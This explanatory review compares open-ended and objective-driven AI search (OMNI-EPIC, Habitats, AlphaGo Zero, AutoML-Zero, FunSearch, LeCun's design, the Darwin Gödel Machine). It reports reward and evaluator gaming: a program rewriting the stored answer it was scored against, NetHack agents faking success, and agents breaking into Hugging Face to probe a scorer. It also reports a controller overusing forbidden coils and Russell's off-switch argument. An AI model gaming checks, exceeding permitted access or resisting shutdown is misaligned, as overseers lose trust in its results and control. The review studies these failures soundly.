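Stanley, Lehman and Clune helped write *OMNI*, which deliberately builds human taste into the system. They chose this partly because formulas for novelty and interest have repeatedly failed, as a search finds ways to score well without producing anything worthwhile. They also think people can sense that an idea has potential before they know where it leads. Language models may have absorbed some of this ability, since people write constantly about what they find interesting or boring.

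They fear that without such guidance, open-ended search will drift into "a vast space of uninspiring mediocrity". They have a good reason to want human-shaped bias, because a search with no fixed target still has to ignore almost everything it could explore, and a language model provides a rough idea of what to ignore. The drawback is that the system may overlook whatever people would have overlooked. Zhang and colleagues can't measure such omissions in their experiments, because they judge success by tasks that people or language models had proposed.

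### OMNI-EPIC and environments written as code

OMNI's agents learned in environments that people had built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environments too. A model first proposes a task in plain language, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Given another prompt, a model then turns the task into a program containing the simulated world, the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt and a test of success. Two tasks can share a world and differ only in the reward. For example, with the same ball and moving target, one program might reward a robot for hitting the target and another might penalise it for touching the target.

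The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned and tasks they failed to learn. It picks one at random, gives the model the entries most similar to it, and asks for a new task that is interesting and learnable. A check then compares the proposal with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it seems uninteresting. An agent trains on each task that passes, usually starting from the network that learned the most similar task. If the agent fails, the model can change the reward or simplify the world and let the agent try again.

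In one run of OMNI-EPIC, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then combined the two into a harder bridge, which a robot also learned to cross. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Over the whole run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one proposal as uninteresting.

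People still chose the robot, its six possible actions, the physics simulator and the three task descriptions that started the run. Faldor and colleagues aim to remove most of these limits eventually by letting the system modify simulators or write new ones. They can't rule out that the system's environments resemble ones in the language model's training data, but they found no matches when they searched online.

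Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that didn't ask for interesting tasks. To measure variety, they converted each task's description and code into a point on a map, divided the map into cells and counted the cells each version filled. The full system filled the most. In these runs they trained no agents and assumed that every task was solvable, so the result applies to the variety of proposed tasks, not to agents' skills. They call the difference significant, but with three runs of each version, an exact form of the test they name can't give a p-value below 0.05.

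Five further runs of each version did include training, and the full system again scored higher. The score was the number of tasks that agents had learned and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system had an advantage on this measure because it already filters its tasks by a similar criterion.

### How the judge could be gamed

Zhang and colleagues expect faults to appear in any model of interestingness once a search optimises against it. Through specification gaming, a task generator trained to score highly with the model might learn to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting but no person finds interesting. The researchers suggest collecting new human ratings and retraining the model as often as necessary, which would involve people directly again.

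Neither version of OMNI trains its generator in this way, and the warning is a prediction, not an experimental result. But the judge in OMNI-EPIC does influence later tasks, because proposals that pass can enter the archive and become examples for the next round. A bias in its judgments could therefore build up over a long run. The noise pictures from the automated version of Picbreeder suggest what that might look like.

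The test of success is another weak point. Faldor and colleagues argue that the test is harder to game than the reward, since the agent doesn't learn from it. But it still determines which tasks enter the archive as learned, and so which ones later agents build on. Ofria's programs in Avida never learned from his test either, yet selection favoured those that passed it for the wrong reason. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with OMNI-EPIC's test 72.7 per cent of the time. An archive built on that test probably contains quite a few tasks that no agent has learned.

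### Habitats and the evolution of rewards

POET keeps the reward fixed, and OMNI-EPIC writes a reward for each task. *Habitats* (2026), by Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama of Google DeepMind, evolves the rewards themselves. Each member of the population pairs a short program that assigns rewards to the agent's behaviour with the policy (the controller) trained under those rewards. The physics, the agent's body and the learning algorithm stay the same.

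Every generation, Habitats tests each policy under every reward in the population. A pair survives if its policy does better under its own reward than any other policy does, and also beats an agent that acts at random. An invented example with two pairs shows how this works:

| | Score under the crawling reward | Score under the jumping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to crawl | 80 | 5 |
| Policy trained to jump | 20 | 12 |
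| Random actions | 10 | 1 |

Scores are compared within each column. The crawler has the highest score under the crawling reward and the jumper has the highest under the jumping reward, so both pairs survive. It doesn't matter that 80 is larger than 12, because each program can use its own scale.

Now suppose the jumper had scored 90 under the crawling reward. Habitats would keep the jumping pair and remove the crawling pair, because practising jumping had produced a better crawler than practising crawling. This happened several times in the experiments. In one run, a policy trained on a complicated arithmetic task with cards displaced the specialists in four simpler tasks.

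The rule tests whether a reward is learnable and whether training on it produces the best policy for it, but not whether anyone would want the behaviour. It would keep a reward for twitching one joint as long as the policy trained on that reward scored highest on it.

A language model in two roles, Planner and Mutator, replaces random mutation. The Planner receives the table of scores and a report on the population's quality and diversity. It decides how many new rewards to create, selects up to three surviving parents for each and writes a short instruction. The Mutator turns the instruction into code. Bolouri and colleagues compared this approach with *Direct Mutation*, in which the Mutator alters surviving rewards without a plan, and *Independent Generation*, in which it writes each reward without access to any parents.

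All three methods ran with three random seeds in four environments: a card game with no built-in aim, a cart with a pole attached, a one-legged hopper and a running figure called Cheetah. The table shows the diversity of the final populations.

| Environment | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
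| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

On average, Habitats was 1.8 times as diverse as Direct Mutation and 2.5 times as diverse as Independent Generation. Habitats' final policies were also slightly better at their own tasks on average, although Direct Mutation did better on that measure over the whole run.

The diversity score can exaggerate small differences between policies. It rescales each column so that the best policy gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then measures how much the rows differ. In the example above, the crawler's row becomes (1, 0) and the jumper's (0, 1), which gives the maximum diversity of 1. But scores of 80 and 79 under the crawling reward would also have become 1 and 0. Larger populations make the score less extreme, but it still depends on the rewards each method invented, so the three methods don't share a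 common scale. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that total computation differed between methods.

The Planner also sees the diversity score as it works. Under its instructions, a value below 0.3 means the population is becoming too uniform, and it should explore when diversity is low. A system with those instructions would likely score higher on diversity than systems without them.

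### Reusing the evolved policies

Bolouri and colleagues also ran a test that did not use the diversity score. They wrote ten card tasks before evolution began and kept them out of the process. They then froze 15 randomly chosen surviving policies from each method. For each task, they trained a controller to choose which frozen policy should act at each step, and compared it with a new policy trained for 20,000 episodes on that task alone.

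After 10,000 episodes, the controller with Habitats policies won 61.7 per cent of these comparisons, counting ties as half a win, compared with 53.3 per cent for Direct Mutation and 46.7 per cent for Independent Generation. After 5,000 episodes, Habitats was slightly behind Direct Mutation, at 46.7 against 48.3 per cent. With ten tasks and three seeds, its later lead over Direct Mutation is less than one extra task per seed. The comparison also excludes the computation used to evolve the policies, and this omission is reasonable only if people reuse the policies many times.

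Some of the "unseen" tasks were also similar to rewards that Habitats had already invented. One required patterns in which two matching cards surround a different one, and Habitats had a reward for exactly that pattern. Others involved sorting cards and collecting three of a kind. Inventing similar tasks is an achievement, since Bolouri and colleagues hadn't given these to the system. But the test is weaker evidence of how the policies would handle a task that isn't an obvious thing to do with cards.

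### Where the goals came from

The most striking result in the paper is a Cheetah that gallops backward. Bolouri and colleagues say that such behaviours appeared without a target, but the environment description they give the language model lists "running backward" among its examples. The hopper's description suggests hopping as high as possible, and one evolved reward produces that behaviour.

Other rewards went further beyond the examples. One encourages the cart to cruise with its pole hanging straight down, which counts as failure in the usual version of the task. In the card game, later rewards involved prime numbers and divisibility, including one for descending sequences such as 8, 4, 2. The game has only cards numbered 1 to 8, so the concept of primes must have come from the language model, which had learned it from people.

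The choice of model also made a large difference. Final diversity in the card game was 62 per cent higher with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 110 per cent higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. As in the automated version of Picbreeder, a newer model wasn't always better. Evolving the rewards means a person doesn't have to write each one, but what the search finds still depends on which people's ideas the model learned and how readily it uses them.

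### Language models as the fitness function

In Habitats, a language model proposes rewards, but measured scores determine which survive. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for selection as well, in tasks where no program can calculate a good score. The system splits a written request into separate requirements, and a judge marks each one as met or not met and explains the failures. A solution that meets four out of five has a fitness of 0.8. After three rounds with four candidates at a time, the system met 61.9 per cent of the requirements in a set of software projects, compared with 39.9 per cent for the best competing system. In a test of following complex instructions, the share of perfect answers rose from 72 to 95 per cent. The 72 per cent came from single attempts by a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, while the evolved answers also benefited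 from feedback by the stronger GPT-4o, so evolution may account for only part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues recognise that candidates could evolve to suit the judge's biases instead of improving. Two of their four benchmarks also take their scores from the judge agent, so they would not reveal this problem. The method is still directed search, with an objective in words instead of numbers. The list of requirements makes the objective easy to read, but an overseer also has to know how the judge interprets it.

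### Reading rewards and reading judges

Habitats gives an overseer much to inspect. The Mutator's instructions require simple rewards with comments that explain their purpose, and the system stores every reward, every table of scores and the language model's stated reasoning. Each new reward is written as code before any agent trains on it, so a person could review it first, but in the experiments the only check was whether the code ran properly. Bolouri and colleagues say that real-world use would need human approval before deployment, as well as reliable ways to halt the system and undo its changes.

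However, an overseer can read a reward without knowing what behavior it will produce. POET's reward fits on one line, but nothing in that line suggests that a walker might stop in front of a gap and stand there until time runs out. The table of scores helps because it records what each policy does, including under rewards it never trained on. An overseer could add a column for something unwanted, such as falls or strain on the joints, and see how every policy scores. That column would have to stay out of the survival rule and the Planner's report, or it would become part of the selection pressure, as in Avida.

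OMNI-EPIC's worlds, rewards and tests are readable code, but the model's standard for which tasks are interesting enough to accept lies in its weights, where it is harder to inspect. An overseer can read the prompt and the reasons the model gives, though Earle and colleagues' caution about such reasons applies here too. A more reliable method is to give the model many pairs of tasks and compare its choices with people's. Anyone who replaced the model with a newer one would have to repeat this comparison, because the standard could change even if the system's own code didn't.

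Neither readable code nor a well-tested judge limits what the system may try. Habitats asks its language model for interesting and diverse behaviour, and the only rewards it tells the model to avoid are copies of earlier ones.

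## Systems built around an explicit goal

AlphaGo Zero, AutoML-Zero and FunSearch each had a goal that people chose and expressed as a score. Some of their results resembled existing human work and others didn't, depending mostly on which other design choices people had kept or removed. This suggests that explicit objectives aren't the main way human bias enters a system. A fixed goal also doesn't guarantee predictable behavior, since many programs have reached high scores in ways their designers never intended.

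### Learning Go from wins and losses

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. That version first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games.

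AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate, v, of the current player's chances of winning. It starts with random weights, so the first games are random too. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It uses p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge the positions they lead to.
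2. It counts how often it explored each move and converts the counts into new probabilities, π, from which it picks its move. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The program adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

The quantity it minimises in the last step is

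(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second grows as p departs from π, and the third keeps the network's weights, θ, small. Apart from the rules, the loop's only information about good play is who won.

Human Go players learn standard corner sequences called joseki, which they have refined over centuries. Silver and colleagues show five that AlphaGo Zero found by itself during training. After about ten hours the program favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it favoured the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, and later it favoured a previously unknown variation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver goes further, saying that the program discovered all the joseki people play and then discarded some of them. He adds that top players now study the program's own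 versions.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from people. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but the program learned them only much later in training.

AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have copied its joseki (standard corner sequences) from people. People and the program must have arrived at the same sequences because these moves work well under the rules of Go. Resemblance to human work is therefore weak evidence of human-shaped bias. Judges who compared the program's corner play after 47 hours of training with existing human play might have wrongly concluded that it had a strong human bias.

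Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from a collection of human games. It played better than the self-taught network at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both networks had an explicit objective, but matching human moves builds in many human habits, while winning builds in hardly any. The content of the objective therefore matters more here than whether there is one.

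AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero and also played to win, but it drew on human games and hand-made features of the board. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games, and DeepMind (2017) notes that it had also defeated the world number one, Ke Jie. After 40 days of training and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. The goal doesn't explain this result, since both programs shared it. DeepMind had removed the human games and the hand-made features together, so it is unclear from the match which of them had limited Master.

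The earlier AlphaGo made surprising moves even though it had trained on human games. In its second game against Lee Sedol, which it won, it played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and Silver recalls that some people thought the operator had made a mistake.

### Evolving learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

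In Go, designers could remove human examples and still rely on the rules to define winning. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove human design from machine learning. Earlier systems for automating machine learning research usually assembled neural networks from expert-designed layers. Real and colleagues argue that such components "bias the search results in favor of human-designed algorithms". They still use accuracy as the goal of the search.

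AutoML-Zero evolves complete learning algorithms, each a program in three parts. *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* computes a prediction for an example, and *Learn* changes the memory once the correct answer is available. The programs can use 65 mathematical operations, which the researchers chose because people typically learn them by the end of high school. They excluded derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

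All the programs start empty. At each step, the system removes the oldest program in the population, picks ten others at random and copies the most accurate of them with a mutation. The mutation might add an instruction, delete one, change a number or completely rewrite one of the three parts. To measure accuracy, the system trains each program on one set of examples and tests it on others. If it uses several tasks, the program's score is the median across them.

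This is directed search throughout. The researchers fixed the operations, the three-part structure and the score that decides which program becomes a parent. Some descriptions suggest otherwise, such as Freethink's *New AI improves itself through Darwinian-style evolution*, which quotes an outside commentator who says the system can run "without any pre-defined parameters".

In the main experiment, the programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The researchers ran the evolution 20 times, and 13 of the resulting algorithms beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network on pairs of object types they hadn't evolved on. The researchers then tuned the best algorithm and compared it with two tuned hand-designed methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each.

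| Images | Evolved algorithm | Two-layer neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.06 | 82.22 | 77.65 |
| House numbers | 88.12 | 85.14 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet photographs, reduced in size | 80.78 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| Items of clothing | 98.60 | 98.21 | 97.90 |

These are modest baselines, and the available operations can't express some techniques that the best image classifiers rely on, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. But the evolved algorithm outperformed a standard human design without starting from any of that design's parts.

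Most of the best algorithm's techniques nonetheless resemble methods that people had already invented, including adding noise to its inputs, rescaling each correction to a fixed size and combining its weights from every stage of training. As with AlphaGo Zero's joseki, these seem to be good solutions to the problem more than copies of human work, although the remaining human choices also made some of them easier to find.

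An earlier experiment shows how much those choices can matter. Real and colleagues generated data with a neural network, restricted the operations to those such networks use, and fixed the length of each part of the program to match known solutions. Under these conditions, evolution appeared to invent backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks. The result also depended on the number of tasks, even though the aim was always to reduce error. When the programs had only one task, evolution wrote the correct weights into the code. It produced a program that could learn the weights only when there were many tasks, such as 100 that each needed different weights.

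In other runs, Real and colleagues started from that working neural network and changed the training conditions. With only 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, compared with none of 30 with 800 examples. With little time to train, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 with more time. With ten kinds of object instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, though the researchers don't know why this helps.

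Removing the ready-made parts made the search much harder. Even for fitting a linear relationship, random search found only one acceptable program in about ten million, and for some simple tasks good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion. This fits the theorem that an unbiased search algorithm will seldom find a small target. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

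Real and colleagues acknowledge that some human bias remains. Their programs process one example at a time, so they can't use techniques that work on groups of examples. The programs also have no loops, so evolution would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately. People labelled the photographs, so the accuracy score depends on human judgement about which pictures show a ship or a truck. The researchers didn't run a version that used the same operations but selected for novelty, so the experiment can't rule out that rewarding accuracy adds its own bias. It does show that designers can remove much of the human design from a system without changing the goal.

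### Searching for programs with a fixed evaluator

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, also evolves programs towards a goal, but a language model writes the changes. Dharna and colleagues, who collected accounts from researchers whose systems had surprised them, describe its work on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in which no three lie on a line in a many-dimensional grid. On a three-by-three grid where lines leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, the largest such set has four points, such as the corners of a small square. In higher dimensions, there are far too many sets to check them all.

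FunSearch looks for a *priority function*, a short program that gives every point a number, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed routine uses these numbers to build a set, and an evaluator checks whether the set is valid and how large it is. The language model then writes variations on the programs that did well. A person no longer has to work out how to construct the set, but the goal is still to make it as large as possible.

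FunSearch found larger sets than any previously known, and because each result was a program, the researchers could read how it worked. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, says the language models had no advanced knowledge of the subject and that the creativity was "a product of hill climbing in the code space", which means repeatedly keeping changes that raise the score.

The researchers made their largest improvement after they reintroduced a human idea. They noticed that one successful program gave the same priority to points whose coordinates were rearranged versions of each other in a certain pattern. They guessed that larger sets with this symmetry might exist and restricted the search to them. This quickly led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of the largest cap sets. The human expectation about the form of the solution made the search more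 productive, partly because it came from the search's own results.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar method to larger programs with more capable language models. Its best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Here too, people supplied the evaluator and left the form of the solution open. As in Habitats, human ideas enter through the language model's training data, even when the objective is purely mathematical.

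Novikov also describes attempts to exploit the evaluator. Some programs returned complex numbers where it expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical values that triggered odd behaviour in the scoring code. In one case, the evaluator compared a program's output with a stored correct answer, and the program found that answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. A separate program can check a cap set without relying on the search, by confirming that no three points lie on a line, but few goals are this easy to verify.

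### What a known score lets an overseer predict

Sheth and colleagues argue that a fixed reward gives an observer grounds for expecting high-reward behaviour. The Go program partly supports this argument, since anyone could have predicted that it would get better at winning, but nobody predicted its new joseki. This unpredictability does no harm in Go because the rules define a win completely and any legal way of winning is acceptable. Specification gaming occurs when a score leaves out part of what people want.

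In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and assumed this would make it finish the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets every time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Someone who knew the scoring rule, where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared could have predicted this strategy, but the scoring rule alone would not have been enough.

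The second case would have been much harder to foresee, and Dharna and colleagues document it in more detail than earlier accounts do. In one task based on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, an agent must reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents with an additional reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. The agents succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, and no earlier method had approached that rate.

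The researchers found that the agents were staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating it makes the player hallucinate, so every monster keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the player took on the Oracle's symbol, and the test recorded a success. Earlier algorithms hadn't found this loophole. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made their agents better explorers, so years of using a test without trouble may be little evidence that it will work with a stronger system.

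In the third case, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold the extremely hot gas, or plasma, needed for nuclear fusion. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Physicists who had spent years designing controllers by hand were impressed until they saw that it was using coils meant for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. They asked the DeepMind team not to do it again. The team retrained the network without access to those coils, and the new controller worked.

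The engineers' habit of not using those coils was a human bias, but a sensible one. The network lacked this bias because nobody had included mechanical strain in the objective or excluded the coils from the available actions. If using the coils had been harmless, the network's use of them would have counted as a discovery.

As Sheth and colleagues predicted, the systems in all three cases produced behaviour that scored highly. An overseer could learn little from the score about how they would do it, and in the first two cases a high score didn't even mean that the system had done the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

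Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman and Clune, present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. Like the earlier collection from digital evolution, theirs can't show how often such things happen. They conclude that writing better objectives may not be the answer, and cite Stanley and Lehman's argument that objectives for hard tasks are inherently deceptive.

But their own examples include systems that exploited a measure of novelty. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen looked different from any screen it had stored. This worked well until the agent got outside, where it stopped in front of animated water, flowers and passers-by. The animation kept producing new screens, so the agent could get more reward by standing there than by travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent began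 to explore again.

Something similar happened in ACES, a system designed to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one required. When the researchers started it with only three examples, the first model began adding comments that listed skills its puzzles didn't require. The second model relied on these comments, so the archive filled up with simple programs filed under the wrong skills. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. Neither case had a fixed final target, so specification gaming can still occur when a measure of variety replaces the goal, because the system can exploit that measure instead.

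### Robots that moved without using their feet

Searching for variety as well as performance can produce surprising results. In one experiment, MAP-Elites searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk and sorted them into a grid by how much each foot touched the ground. For the entry with no foot contact, it found a way for the robot to flip upside down and move quickly with its feet in the air.

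Batra and colleagues later saw something similar with a simulated humanoid. Simulations like theirs normally end an attempt when the robot's body drops below a certain height, because a robot that has fallen over seldom learns anything useful. They removed this rule and searched for walking styles with every possible amount of foot contact. They had assumed that zero foot contact was unachievable, but the robot fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips, with its torso and hands held up and its feet hardly touching the ground.

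The researchers removed the height rule, which reflected a human expectation about walking, but still rewarded forward movement. The rule had partly served as an objective, because it ended any attempt that didn't look like walking. A designer who reads only the reward can easily miss a rule like this.

Dharna and colleagues call the sliding humanoid an exploit, but the six-legged robot in particular was a valid result of the search, which was meant to find a fast robot for each pattern of foot contact. The grid also made the result easy to notice, because a researcher who sees an entry in a cell that ought to be empty has a good reason to watch that robot. The NetHack agents' 40 per cent success rate gave no such warning, and it seemed like a good result until someone watched the games.

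### LeCun's case for explicit goals

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks explicit objectives will make advanced AI controllable. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that plans each action by minimising a cost function. In later lectures he called this approach "objective-driven AI" and contrasted it with language models, which produce answers one piece at a time.

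The main parts work together as follows. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A *world model* predicts how that state would change if the system took a particular action. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, with lower numbers for better states. An actor then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The system carries out the first action or two, observes what happened and plans again. For a plan that leads through the predicted states s₁ to sₜ, the total is

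C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₜ), where C(s) = fixed cost(s) + learned cost(s).

Engineers write the fixed part, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost. He wants it to be unalterable by learning because a system that could modify it might drift towards bad behaviour. It might be high when a robot is close to a fire and low when its battery is full. The learned part, or critic, predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later, so that the system can avoid trouble beyond the end of its plan. LeCun also suggests that the intrinsic cost could reward curiosity, which would add some exploration to a system with explicit goals.

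In his lectures, he separates the task objective from *guardrail objectives*, which apply whatever the task is. One of his examples is a household robot that shouldn't wave its arms while holding a knife near people.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of objective combine. A robot has to carry a cup of tea across a room where a child is playing. The direct route has a low task penalty of 4 because it is quick, but a guardrail penalty of 10 because it passes close to the child. A longer route has a task penalty of 7 and no guardrail penalty. The totals are 14 and 7, so the robot takes the longer route. If the engineers had given the guardrail a tenth of that weight, the totals would have been 5 and 7, and the robot would have taken the direct route past the child.

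LeCun calls such a system controllable for two main reasons. First, it chooses every action by minimising the stated costs, so the guardrails apply each time it acts. Developers mostly use examples to train language models to behave safely, and an unusual prompt can fall outside what those examples covered. Second, people can change what the system does by changing an objective, without retraining the whole system. An overseer could also inspect a plan, its predicted consequences and its cost before the system carried it out. The systems that evolved without a goal offer nothing comparable.

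Researchers have built parts of this design. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Meta that included LeCun, describes one. The group trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the desired result, a robot arm used the model to plan movements that would bring the predicted scene closer to the picture. It could pick up and place objects in laboratories it hadn't trained in. This demonstrates planning by minimising a cost function, but the function measured only the distance from the goal picture, so the experiment didn't test guardrails. LeCun remains committed to the general approach, and in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

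One objection is that people specify costs badly. In an online debate in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that even a robot with the simple goal of fetching coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that a competent designer would include safeguards in the objective and a way to add new terms if unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He said societies similarly use education and laws to shape what people want.

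A hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI gives some idea of how well this might work. Researchers rewarded one team of agents for staying hidden and another for finding them, in a simulated space with movable walls, ramps and boxes. At first the space had no boundaries, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers stopped this by adding boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area, which is the kind of extra term LeCun has in mind. The seekers later learned to stand on a box and ride it over the hiders' defences, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the boundary wall.

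Each correction, including the tokamak team's, fixed the behaviour that had prompted it. LeCun's reply is reasonable when the first failure is easy to see and does little harm, as in hide-and-seek. But the tokamak could have broken before anyone corrected the controller, and the NetHack agents' failure looked like success. Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining systems each time someone finds an exploit can't reliably prevent the next one.

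LeCun's design also depends on an accurate world model, which better costs can't provide. In the tea example, if the model wrongly predicts that the child will move away, the guardrail cost of the direct route falls to zero and the robot takes it, even though the engineers wrote the guardrail correctly. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into a similar problem when they trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent had to avoid fireballs, and it found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game. The agent could also see the model's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to exploit.

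A planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost will tend to find such errors, since a plan wrongly predicted to be safe scores as well as one that is safe. An overseer of LeCun's system would therefore have to test the world model as well as read the costs, especially in situations unlike the model's training data, where Ha and Schmidhuber say such a model is most likely to be wrong.

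## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Like the system LeCun proposes, it has a fixed goal, in this case to score well on programming tests. But it keeps the working versions of itself in an open-ended archive, including many that score badly. Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, both on the team, had earlier worked on OMNI.

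The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for most real changes, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

### How the loop works

Each agent is a Python program built around a language model. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changes. The agent edits the code around it, which contains the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. Each round goes as follows:

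1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually goes on to a larger set.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

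The last step is a minimal criterion, because a child that scores half as well as its parent is still kept. The rule doesn't measure how new an agent is, although Zhang and colleagues describe keeping agents that are "interestingly new".

Better agents are more likely to become parents, unless they already have many children. Each agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

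where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked.

Weaker agents stay in the archive because they may be stepping stones to better ones. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Another important ancestor replaced the crude editing tool with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another, and many later agents built on it.

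### Gains with and without the archive

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is unsurprising, because picking the best of many agents on a small sample favours those that were lucky on it.

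Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Archive, but always picks the best scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the first agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |

Removing the archive lowers performance the most, but it also removes any way to go back after a bad edit. The version that always picks the best scorer is more informative because it can still return to an older agent. Its lower scores suggest that sometimes selecting weaker agents added about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. The version with a fixed editor tests whether agents that become better at coding also become better at improving agents, and the results suggest that they do.

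The evidence is thin, though, because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. Running the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 without the archive or with a fixed editor.

These comparisons support the argument about stepping stones, but they don't test whether objectives cause human-shaped bias, since every version pursued the same score. The improvements were also ones a human engineer would recognise, such as viewing part of a file, making several attempts and choosing the best, and keeping a record of what had failed. The language models had learned from people's code, and the instructions to o1 included detailed advice on what makes a good tool.

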